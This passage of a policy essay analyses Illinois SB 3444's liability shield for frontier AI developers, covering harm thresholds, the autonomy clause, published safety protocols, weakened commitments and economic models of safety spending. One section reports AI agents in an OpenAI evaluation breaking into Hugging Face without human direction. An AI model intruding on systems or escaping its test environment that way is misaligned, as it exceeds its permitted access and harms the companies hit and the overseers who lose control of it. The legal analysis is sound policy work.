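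Injuries can also worsen over time. If the 99 victims won their case in the second year and another survivor became seriously ill in the third, the company might ask the court to undo the judgment. Courts rarely reopen final judgments, so victims who had already won would probably keep their money, but anyone whose case was still pending could lose. SB 3444 sets no cutoff date for the count. If the total were close to 100, the developer would have a reason to delay the trial, and the victims would have a reason to settle quickly for less.

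The wording also causes problems well above the threshold. The bill protects a developer from liability for "critical harms", which it defines to include deaths, serious injuries and property damage of at least $1 billion, but not slight injuries or smaller property losses. Read literally, it would let a passenger who spent one night in hospital sue for negligence even if 150 people had died in the same attack. The railway could sue for the cost of decontaminating the station, but the families of the dead could not sue at all. A court might avoid this result by treating every loss from the attack as part of one critical harm, but that would extend the shield beyond the bill's words.

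### The terms SB 3444 leaves open

The bill does not define "materially enabled", which would help the developer in most cases. Plaintiffs who win on negligence have already proved that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, and the developer can usually reply that such a contribution was material. From the start, the developer can both deny that its model played any part and argue that the shield applies if it did.

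An earlier version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, had a stricter test that covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to" the model. A shield that used this test would preserve the claims of victims whose attacker got only minor help from the model. SB 53's "materially contribute" would be a poor replacement because it is, if anything, looser than "materially enabled".

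SB 3444 does not define "serious injury." Neither do SB 53 and the laws that follow it, but they don't need a definition because their main duties don't depend on the number of casualties. After a gas release at a station, a court applying SB 3444 would have to decide whether to count a man who recovered fully after a week on a ventilator, or a woman with no physical injury who can no longer enter a station. If the gas reached 500 people, whether the court counted any hospital stay or only lasting damage could determine whether the threshold was met.

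The property test is even harder to apply. Lawyers usually use "damages" for the money a court awards and "damage" for the harm itself, so "damages to rights in property" could refer to repair costs, lost market value or the sum the plaintiffs claim. The drafter removed "money" from New York's phrase, so victims of a huge theft could argue that stolen bank balances do not count and that they can still sue. SB 53 defines property as tangible or intangible, which would include data and software, but SB 3444 does not define it.

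Unlike New York's current act and the FRONTIER Act, SB 3444 doesn't exclude loss of share value. A large listed company can lose $1 billion of market value within hours of announcing a break-in, and a developer whose model had broken in on its own could try to count that loss toward the threshold. SB 3444 also doesn't adjust the $1 billion threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its own. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $550 million in today's money after 20 years, so the shield would slowly expand to cover smaller disasters.

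It is also unclear whether a developer can add up separate incidents to reach the threshold. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* described critical harm under New York's first bill as "an event", but neither that bill nor SB 3444 requires the harm to come from a single event. Suppose ten unrelated people use the same model to make toxic gas over two years, and each attack seriously injures ten people. Under California's definition these are ten incidents, each far below the threshold. Under SB 3444 the developer could count 100 victims and claim protection against all their lawsuits, including those from the first attack that were about to succeed. The victims could point out that the bill refers to "a" weapon, but courts often read the singular in a statute as including the plural. A single-incident rule would settle this case, but it would raise a dispute over whether malicious software that spreads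 for two months is one incident or thousands.

### A criminal state of mind in a machine

The autonomy clause applies only if the model's conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human" and the crime requires intent, recklessness or negligence. These terms describe how people think or how much care they take. A court could apply them to a model in two ways.

A court could ask whether a human who deliberately did what the model did would have committed a crime. Almost any destructive act would then qualify. Deliberately cutting off a hospital's power, for example, is a crime. Or the court could look for something resembling intent in the model, perhaps in the reasoning it wrote before acting. To get the shield, the developer would then have to prove that its model acted with something like criminal intent, while maintaining that releasing the model was not reckless.

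If courts looked inside the model for intent, a developer could be better protected from liability when its model behaved worse. Suppose a model that controls drug pumps kills 120 patients through an innocent mistake that would not have been a crime if a human had made it. The families can sue for negligence. If the model poisoned the same patients deliberately, the harm would be critical and the families would have to prove that the developer was reckless. SB 3444 narrows this difference by accepting crimes of ordinary negligence, so the developer need only show that a human as careless as the model would have broken some criminal law. But this also brings more accidents under the shield.

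SB 53 partly avoids the problem of intent by naming the conduct it covers. A court can identify a cyberattack from what the model did, but whether an act is murder or theft still depends on what the killer or thief intended.

### Cyberattacks under human direction

Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to write malicious software, chooses an electricity company as its target and directs the model at each step. The power fails, and 200 hospital patients die. SB 3444's weapons clause does not apply because malicious software is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The autonomy clause does not apply because humans directed the attack. The harm is therefore not critical under the bill, so the families can sue for negligence even though the death toll is twice the threshold.

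Press accounts of New York's first bill, which used the same wording, implied a broader definition. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* included among critical harms a model that "could help a person commit a foreseeable crime". Under the bill, a model's help to a human criminal counts only if it involves one of the listed weapons.

A developer might still argue that the autonomy clause covers the gang's attack, since the clause includes "aiding and abetting". It could say that the model composed its answers without human supervision, and that a person who gave the same help would have been an accomplice. But anyone who helps make a chemical weapon for an attack is also an accomplice, so this reading would make the weapons clause almost redundant, which courts try to avoid when they interpret statutes. The gang's instructions also look like meaningful human intervention.

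The harder case is a criminal who types one sentence, such as an order to disable a certain company's network, and lets the model work alone for three days. If a court decided that one instruction was too little to be "meaningful", the developer could claim the shield. The shield would then cover more attacks as models came to need less guidance, even if legislators never voted to broaden it.

Other texts explicitly cover cyberattacks directed by humans. SB 1047 covered precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure, and the FRONTIER Act covers help with cyber weapons. Omitting these attacks creates a gap in developers' duties under a safety statute but preserves victims' claims under a liability shield. Updating SB 3444 with the FRONTIER Act's list of weapons would therefore expand developers' protection.

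### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion is a useful test of the autonomy clause because no human directed the attack, although a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's staff intervened by designing the evaluation. The conduct was also arguably criminal by human standards, since a person who deliberately breaks into a company's computers without permission usually commits an offence.

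The harm was far below both thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) noted that no incident the leading labs had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. So even if SB 3444 had been in force and applied to the case, Hugging Face would have kept any negligence claim it had.

A law that imposes duties can use a much lower trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" even if no harm results. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay whose author disclaims legal expertise, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would not have qualified on that ground. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington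 halts dangerous AI* reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over where to set such limits.

The Hugging Face case fell short of critical harm under SB 3444 mainly because the damage was too small. If the agents had destroyed $1 billion worth of customers' models and data, the harm would probably have been critical. OpenAI could then have claimed the shield, depending on how the publication conditions apply to a model under test, which is unsettled.

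### In defence of a number, and how to repair it

A numerical threshold is easier to apply than SB 1047's "mass casualties", which could mean 20 people or 2,000. Insurers can write a policy around a number, and after most disasters a court can count the dead without much argument. SB 53 takes a similar approach to defining which models and companies it covers. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to those definitions, it must aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

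A harm threshold is fairly simple, and outsiders can usually verify whether it has been met, but no developer can apply it before the harm occurs. When a company releases a model, it cannot know whether an accident or attack will injure 20 people or 200, or therefore whether the shield will cover the resulting claims.

A high threshold also confines an unusual rule to extreme events. Ordinary law would still govern the Tumbler Ridge suits and claims over a single suicide. A legislature worried about losses large enough to bankrupt a developer has a sensible reason to set the threshold well above these cases and to limit which causes of harm qualify.

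Defenders can add that every fixed line produces hard cases, as filing deadlines do, and that few disasters will have almost exactly 100 victims. This is a good answer to the worry about lawyers looking for one additional serious injury. But it does not justify making a careless developer pay for 99 victims and nothing for 1,000.

The legislature could fix this by capping the developer's liability at the threshold. The developer would pay at most 99 times the average loss per victim, and all the victims would share the money. The figures below again assume a negligent developer and an average loss of $3 million.

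| Victims | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 | Cap at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| 99 | $297 million | $297 million | $297 million |
| 100 | $300 million | $0 | $297 million |
| 1,000 | $3 billion | $0 | $297 million |

With 1,000 victims, each would receive $297,000, about a tenth of the average loss. The limit would still be generous to the developer, but the developer would no longer save money by proving that more people were hurt.

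Better drafting could deal with most of the other problems:

- Count only the victims of one incident, define an incident by its common cause and duration, and set a date on which the count becomes final.
- Define serious injury by a medical standard, such as permanent impairment, and specify whether the shield also covers slight injuries and smaller property losses from the same incident.
- Define property, exclude lost share value and adjust the sum for inflation.
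- Replace the imaginary human criminal with a list of acts that a court can identify without finding a state of mind.
- Make the developer prove that the harm meets the definition.

If a legislature wants safety duties and a liability shield in the same act, it should give them separate thresholds. The duties could apply to any model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the shield could cover only disasters that kill at least 1,000. If both used the same threshold, lowering it to make developers prepare for smaller disasters would also shield them from liability for those disasters.

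## Checking whether a published protocol shows care

When a disaster passes the threshold in SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the victims' negligence claims usually depend on two documents that the developer wrote. One is the safety protocol, which under section 15(a) must give a "high-level summary" of seven things. The table lists them beside invented answers about chemical weapons that a developer doing the minimum might give.

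| Subject | What the developer must summarise | A minimal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How it assesses the risk of reasonably foreseeable critical harms | "We ask the model 50 questions about toxic chemicals." |
| Thresholds | The levels at which a model poses a critical risk, how it decides whether a model has reached them, and examples of what it may do then | "If the model answers more than half, managers may consider further safeguards." |
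| Mitigations | What it does to reduce those harms and how it judges whether this works | "We train the model to refuse, then ask the 50 questions again." |
| Outside assessors | Whether and how it will use third parties | "We do not use them." |
| Security | Its cybersecurity practices and how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering | "Staff need two passwords." |
| Monitoring | How it will watch for critical harm and respond, if it deploys the model itself | "We read user complaints and may close accounts." |
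| New risks | How it decides that a model presents material new risks and needs more assessment | "The head of research decides." |

The bill sets no standard for how good the tests, thresholds or safeguards must be, so a developer could defend all seven of these answers. A court might still reject one or two as too thin to count as a summary.

The transparency report must identify the model and summarise both the results of those assessments and what the developer did to address any risks it found.

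Many companies' protocols already cover more than SB 3444 requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of existing protocols by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a timetable for evaluations, oversight of whether the company carries out its policy, and a procedure for updating it. SB 3444 does not require a developer to explain any of these.

### Existence, adherence and adequacy

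A judge could ask whether the documents exist, whether the developer followed its protocol, and whether the protocol was good enough. SB 3444 requires the documents to exist, but it requires the developer to follow the protocol only until the model is released, and it doesn't require the protocol to be good enough.

The railway families' complaint is about whether the protocol was adequate. Suppose it promised the 50 questions in the table and the company's staff asked all 50. The families would say that 50 direct questions could never show what the model would tell a patient man who split his request into smaller questions. That argument would be central to an ordinary negligence case, but under the bill it matters only if it helps to prove recklessness, for instance because the staff knew the questions were worthless.

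The families could argue that section 15(a) contains an adequacy test, because it refers to protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate risk of critical harm", and that 50 direct questions do not assess that risk. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the section requires the developer to document its own practices, whatever they are.

A respectable reason for leaving adequacy out is that legislators cannot write good tests for models that change every few months, while publication lets researchers, journalists and customers criticise a weak protocol before anyone gets hurt. How well this works depends on what developers publish and whether they follow it.

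### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assesses nine companies in the July edition of its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety protocols, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not. Press reports named the five that publish as the companies likely to qualify for SB 3444's shield, so they would have to do little more than they already do to meet the publication condition.

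The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains each expert knew best. Anthropic received a B- for its safety protocols, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Reviewers complained that the thresholds are rarely numerical, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that xAI has not said who makes the decisions. The overall grades are less useful for judging a shield, because they also reflect matters such as military work and whether a company has endorsed a statement against building superintelligence.

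*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' protocols against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent.

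Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation and nuclear power are a harsh benchmark for such a young industry. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the Future of Life Institute used for this domain, although the institute's own panel did the grading. The more important finding for a shield is that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development. A developer that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one and deciding against it.

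A broader measure, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, rates how much companies disclose about their models and business. Its December 2025 edition gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the year before, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. The differences between companies are more informative than the fall in the average. IBM scored 95, and Stanford University (2025) concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Because the index measures disclosure, IBM's score does not mean that its models are safer than other companies' models.

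### Whether developers keep to their protocols

Outsiders know much less about whether developers follow their protocols. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, explains that most protocols are recent, little relevant information is public, and no standardised external audits exist. It cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies had fulfilled them unevenly. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

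Some of the best evidence comes from a developer's review of itself. On the web page about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its main safety protocol, Anthropic (2026) still carries a list from October 2024 of the places where it had fallen short:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
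- In one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged these lapses to pose minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months. The second lapse is the most relevant to the railway case, because the families also say the company failed to elicit what its model could do.

Under SB 3444, such a list could put a developer's shield at risk. The bill requires that the developer "adhered" to its protocol, with no exception for lapses that were trivial or did not contribute to the harm. In theory, a developer could lose the whole shield because it finished an evaluation three days late. A court might accept substantial compliance, but a cautious lawyer would not count on it and would advise the developer to replace "every three months" with "regularly". The condition therefore encourages developers to make promises too vague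 to break. A drafter could reduce this problem by counting only material breaches, or only breaches that contributed to the harm.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own protocol faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and it is unclear whether the Attorney General has used this power yet. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation.

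The first official reports may provide little evidence. According to ZwillGen, state officials must publish annual reports from January 2027, but the one on safety incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Employees are more likely to provide useful evidence. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report safety risks or violations, requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their legal fees. SB 3444 has no similar provisions.

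SB 3444's sanction for non-adherence is much heavier than SB 53's. A developer that lost the shield after a catastrophe might owe billions, while SB 53's $1 million penalty is trivial to a company of this size. But the developer would owe the larger sum only if a catastrophe happened and the victims found out about the lapse, whereas the Attorney General can enforce SB 53 before anyone is hurt.

### Rewriting the standard

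A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, originally committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which implicitly required Anthropic to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

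Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic also promised a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but nonbinding. It promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

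Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. Its capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Governments had also moved slowly on safety. A company acting alone might be unable to implement the safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

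These are serious reasons, and a company should be able to correct a promise it made before it understood the technology. Critics object that the old pledge was valuable because it was hard to withdraw. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments". In an online discussion of the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, but that freedom is not an obligation a court can enforce.

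The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Its reviewers were especially worried about clauses that let a developer relax its standards if competitors do, because every company could then wait for another to go first.

Suppose the railway company's protocol had promised that outside chemists would test the model before release. A rival is about to launch, so on Monday the company posts a new protocol without that promise, and on Friday it releases the model. The company would say that it had published a protocol and followed it. SB 3444 does not specify which version counts, and it does not require developers to give notice of a change, explain it or archive old versions. The families could argue that the company had to honour the promise it made when it began testing, but the bill's wording gives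 them little support.

SB 53 goes further by requiring a developer that materially changes its protocol to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how much readers learn from such explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' protocols and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. For eight of these revisions, which contained 392 material changes, the developer had published some account of what changed. For 64 percent of those changes, a reader of the account alone could not have learned which commitment had changed and in what direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if the developer gets credit for mentioning at least the general class of commitment.

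Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Anthropic's February rewrite made 56 changes of these kinds and four that strengthened a commitment, and it added 26 new commitments. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI-driven research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

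Zhu's figures are rough. He and several language models did the coding, with no second human to check it, and the models disagreed most about whether a company had properly announced a change. Weakening a commitment also doesn't always reduce safety, since a developer might drop a test that never worked. But Zhu's most useful evidence for a drafter does not depend on those judgements. Developers had replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, without giving the new text its own identifier, and two of these replacements made material changes. In a lawsuit over a shield, the parties could dispute which text was on the website on the day of release.

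There could also be a dispute over which document is the protocol. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements such as SB 53's. Zhu reports that the framework's changelog describes four versions, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changes. A separate document for legal compliance is fine in itself, but under a shield, a developer could put modest promises in that document and ambitious ones in another, where breaking them would not affect its protection.

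A bill could deal with much of this by requiring the developer to file every version with a state office, along with a list of the commitments it has changed. The bill could also hold the developer to the version in force when it began testing the model, unless it had announced a change at least 30 days before release.

### The price of candour

Because SB 3444 withdraws the shield from reckless developers, a frank transparency report can harm the company that publishes it. Suppose the railway company's testers did try splitting up the questions, and the model gave them part of a recipe for toxic gas. If the report described this result and explained why managers considered the remaining risk acceptable, the families would quote it after the attack as proof that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. They would have nothing to quote from a vague report that mentioned only that the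 company had tested for chemical risks and strengthened its safeguards.

The company would be safer still if it never tried the trick, since it cannot consciously disregard a risk that nobody there has noticed. Ordinary negligence law also discourages candour, because a frank report helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable. But ignorance is a poor defence under that law, since failing to run an obvious test can itself be careless, and the shield removes this incentive to test.

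Defenders of the shield can reply that leaving out an alarming result is risky too. Section 20 requires a summary of the assessment results, so a developer that omits one may not have published a valid report. If so, it would lose the shield, and the families would need to prove only negligence. Concealment also looks terrible to a jury if the results come out later, through discovery or a whistleblower. And a frank report is partly evidence of care, because it can show that the company responded to a danger it found by adding safeguards and explaining its reasoning in public.

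This reply works well against a developer that hides a result completely, but less well against one that describes the result in bland language, because the bill does not specify how detailed the summary must be and lets the developer redact "proprietary information". A lawyer could probably draft a report that was complete enough to keep the shield but too general to prove recklessness. This is a prediction from the incentives, since no developer has yet had to write a report under such a shield. Zhu's data are consistent with it. In their accounts, developers failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one, although Zhu does not infer a motive.

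The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is a bill that would protect developers from liability for certain errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer must publish a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour. It may redact those instructions only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must give a written reason for each redaction at the time. If it discovers a new and material way in which the product fails, it must update the documents within 30 days or lose its immunity for any harm that the missing update causes after that deadline.

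Copying these rules into SB 3444 would make bland reports harder to defend, but developers would still need to withhold details that could help an attacker. A legislature could instead require developers to give a state official the complete report in confidence and publish a redacted version with reasons for the redactions.

The RISE Act does not remove the penalty for frankness either, since it also denies protection to reckless developers. A bill could bar plaintiffs from using the transparency report as proof of recklessness but still let them use the company's internal files. Similarly, American courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by showing that the defendant fixed a hazard after the accident, partly because allowing such evidence might discourage repairs. The drawback is that, before discovery, the report may be the only evidence the railway families have of what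 the company knew.

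## Working out the effect on safety spending

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of economists' standard model of how much care people take when an accident would mostly hurt someone else. His *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) starts with an accident that would cost its victims 100. Someone who takes no care has a 15 percent chance of causing it. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 percent, and high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent.

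The expected harm is the harm multiplied by its probability. Adding it to the cost of care gives 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is therefore best for society, even though high care would prevent more accidents. People who must pay for all the harm they cause face the same totals, so they choose moderate care. People who pay for none of the harm take no care, because care would cost them money and bring them no benefit.

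If a developer spends x on care and p(x) is the resulting chance of a catastrophe, it will choose the x that minimises x + p(x) × L, where L is what the developer itself would lose. It spends the right amount for society only if L equals the whole harm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) explains that L is often smaller because the victims may never sue or the company may be unable to pay them.

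Inability to pay is called the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell explains that a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. By the same reasoning, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on care has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with its next model, and the catastrophe would do $200bn of harm. Spending x on care lowers the chance to p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/$100m), so every $69m halves it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the curve for any real model.

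The developer keeps spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. On this curve, it stops when its expected loss, p(x) × L, falls to $100m. The chance of a catastrophe is then $100m divided by L, and the developer has spent $100m × ln(L/$10bn). If it has less than $10bn to lose, it spends nothing.

| What the developer would lose | Spending on care | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total social cost |
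|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn (all the harm) | $300m | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | $100m | $400m |
| $50bn (everything the company is worth) | $161m | 0.2% (1 in 500) | $400m | $561m |
| $15bn (lost business only) | $41m | 0.67% (1 in 150) | $1,333m | $1,374m |

The top row describes a company rich enough to pay for all the harm. (Counting its lost business would raise its safety spending by about $7m.) The company in the middle row is worth $50bn and would lose all of it to the victims. In the bottom row, the same company has a shield that cost it almost nothing. The victims cannot sue, but customers leave and the company loses $15bn of its value. The total social cost leaves out lost business because rivals would probably gain much of it.

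This cheap shield cuts the developer's spending by $120m and raises the expected harm to everyone else by $933m. The recklessness exception in Illinois SB 3444 would reduce the effect slightly. If victims had a one-in-ten chance of proving recklessness and taking the developer's other $35bn, the developer would spend $62m instead of $41m.

The company has little reason to buy insurance, so insurance would not restore the missing care. Suppose an insurer could observe the company's care and offered to cover the full $200bn at a fair price. The company would spend $300m on care and $100m on the premium, a total of $400m. Without insurance, its spending on care and expected loss total $261m. As Shavell points out, part of the premium would cover harm that the company would never have to pay for if it were uninsured.

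### A shield that requires real spending

Now suppose the developer gets the shield only if it spends a set amount on care, that all of this spending reduces the risk, and that a court can always tell whether the developer complied. Without the shield, the developer's spending and expected loss total $261m. With the shield, spending $248m would leave it with an expected loss of about $13m from lost business, for the same total. It would therefore accept any requirement up to about $248m.

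With $248m of safety spending, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,200, and the total social cost would be $415m. That is much lower than under liability alone and close to the minimum possible cost of $400m.

A requirement between $161m and $248m would thus raise the developer's safety spending above the $161m that liability produces. A requirement below $161m would reduce spending, because the developer would take the shield and spend only the required amount. If the requirement were above $248m, the developer would decline the shield and keep spending $161m.

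The shield can have such a strong effect on safety spending because it removes the whole liability at once. Shavell observes that negligence works the same way. A company that must pay for every accident gains from extra care only by making accidents less likely, whereas a company that meets the negligence standard escapes liability entirely.

A court may not discover that a developer broke the shield's conditions, so a developer can spend less on safety than the law requires and still try to claim the shield. The next table shows how the chance of discovery after a catastrophe affects the same $50bn company.

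| Chance that a lapse comes out | Largest requirement the developer would obey | Spending if the law requires more than that |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $248m | $161m |
| 50% | $197m | $118m |
| 28% | $161m | $91m |
| 10% | $113m | $62m |

If the chance of discovery is below about 28 percent, no requirement can raise spending to the level that liability alone would produce. Demanding more would lower spending further, because the developer would stop complying. A state inspection before release could raise the chance of discovery considerably. SB 3444 requires neither an inspection nor much spending, so it resembles the almost free shield in this model.

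The additional care comes from the requirement, and the shield only gives the developer a reason to accept the requirement. A legislature with the power and the votes to require $248m of spending could get the same care without taking away anyone's legal claim.

### Comparing the shield with the law as it is

The $161m figure assumes strict liability. Suppose instead that negligence law applies and that a well-informed court would demand $300m of care, the best amount for society. Meeting that standard would cost the $50bn company about $307m, including its expected loss of business. Falling short would cost it $261m, so it would deliberately do that and still spend $161m on care.

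A company worth about $80bn or more would instead meet the court's standard and spend $300m, because carelessness would cost it at least $308m. If it could get a shield by spending $248m, it would take the shield and cut its spending by $52m. The same clause would therefore make a poorer developer more careful and a richer one less careful. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule can produce the right amount of care even from companies that could not pay for all the harm, if their assets are large enough. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence if care takes money rather than effort. Money spent on care reduces what victims can collect, but in this example the spending is well under 1 percent of the company's value, too little to change the figures noticeably.

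Victims with a good case may also lose because they cannot establish duty or causation. If the $50bn company expects to escape liability half the time, it has $32.5bn at stake on average and spends only $118m on care. A shield that required $150m of care would then increase its spending, although the same shield would reduce spending if victims were certain to win. Evidence that existing tort law is weak therefore strengthens the case for a shield, provided that the bill requires substantial care. If the bill requires only documents, weak tort law just means that the shield does less damage.

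### Uncertain courts

A developer also has to guess how much care a future jury will expect. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) analyse a company in this position in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Spending more makes an accident less likely and makes a court more likely to find that the company took enough care.

If the company is slightly unsure what standard a court will apply, it spends too much on safety, because going a little beyond the standard it expects costs little and protects it. If it is very unsure, it spends too little, because another dollar hardly improves its chances in court. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a familiar risk with settled standards, and genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose standards nobody can predict. Frontier AI resembles genetic engineering in this respect.

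In the invented example, take a company that could pay the whole $200bn, and ignore its lost business. It expects a court to demand $300m of care but knows the standard may be higher or lower. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20m, it spends about $322m on care. If the standard deviation is $200m, it spends about $271m.

Kolstad and colleagues then add a regulation that sets a known minimum. The company stops hoping that a court will accept less than the minimum, so it spends more. The best minimum is lower than the best total amount of care, because liability supplies the rest. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs a mild extra premise.)

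This is a good argument for giving AI developers a clear minimum standard, but not for a shield. In the model, a company does more than the minimum because it fears it could still be liable after meeting it, and a shield would remove that fear.

Shavell's 1983 model leads to a similar conclusion. In his numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator who cannot tell the companies apart must set one standard for all. If the regulator relies on the standard alone, the best one requires each company to spend about $86 on safety. If each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, liability works better than the standard, and using both works better still, with the standard lowered to $70. If each has $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, the $86 standard is best and liability adds nothing. So replacing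 liability with even a good standard reduces care, unless liability was already too weak to make any company exceed the standard.

Mistakes by courts can also discourage useful activity. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) considers companies that benefit society in ways they aren't paid for. If courts sometimes punish safe companies by mistake, some of these companies never enter the market. A regulator can encourage them to enter by deciding in advance which companies are safe and limiting their liability.

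Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that complete protection is best only if even a careless company does more good than harm. Otherwise compliance should reduce damages but not eliminate them. In the invented example, a developer that took no care would cause $2bn of expected harm, so its model would have to bring society more than $2bn in benefits. A very useful model might pass this test. However, their argument relies on a regulator that examines each company and orders those it considers unsafe to take precautions, and a shield that depends on publication has no such regulator.

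### Several developers

Developers also differ in how much they could lose. Suppose a start-up is worth $12bn and would lose $4bn of business after a catastrophe even if nobody could sue it. Without a shield, it spends $18m on care. It would accept a shield that required spending up to about $104m, so it would refuse one that required $248m. If the legislature lowered the requirement to $100m, the start-up's spending would rise more than fivefold, but the $50bn company's would fall from $161m to $100m. A requirement that varied with a company's assets could avoid this trade-off, but companies would then have a reason to hold the risky model in a poorly funded subsidiary.

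Competition makes testing more expensive. If a month of tests lets a rival release first, the developer counts the lost sales as part of the cost of testing, so it tests less at any given level of liability. A shield with demanding conditions could help, because each developer that accepted it would get a private reward for testing, whether or not its rivals tested too.

On the other hand, Hou (2023), a working paper on limited liability, suggests that shields are harder to justify in a competitive industry. In Hou's model, limiting a firm's liability makes it produce more but take less care, which can be worthwhile if people outside the firm benefit greatly from its output. More competition reduces the gain in output, which strengthens the case for making firms pay more of the damages. Whether this applies to frontier AI depends on how closely developers' models compete. If one company's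 model did something no other could, a legislature might have more reason to worry about driving that company out of the market.

### Care that no rule can specify

The $248m result depends on every required dollar reducing the risk. Suppose only a quarter does, and the developer spends the rest on repeating familiar tests and writing reports. The $50bn company would accept a requirement of up to about $160m. Its total spending would then be about $161m, the same as under liability alone. But only about $41m of it would reduce the risk, so the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 500.

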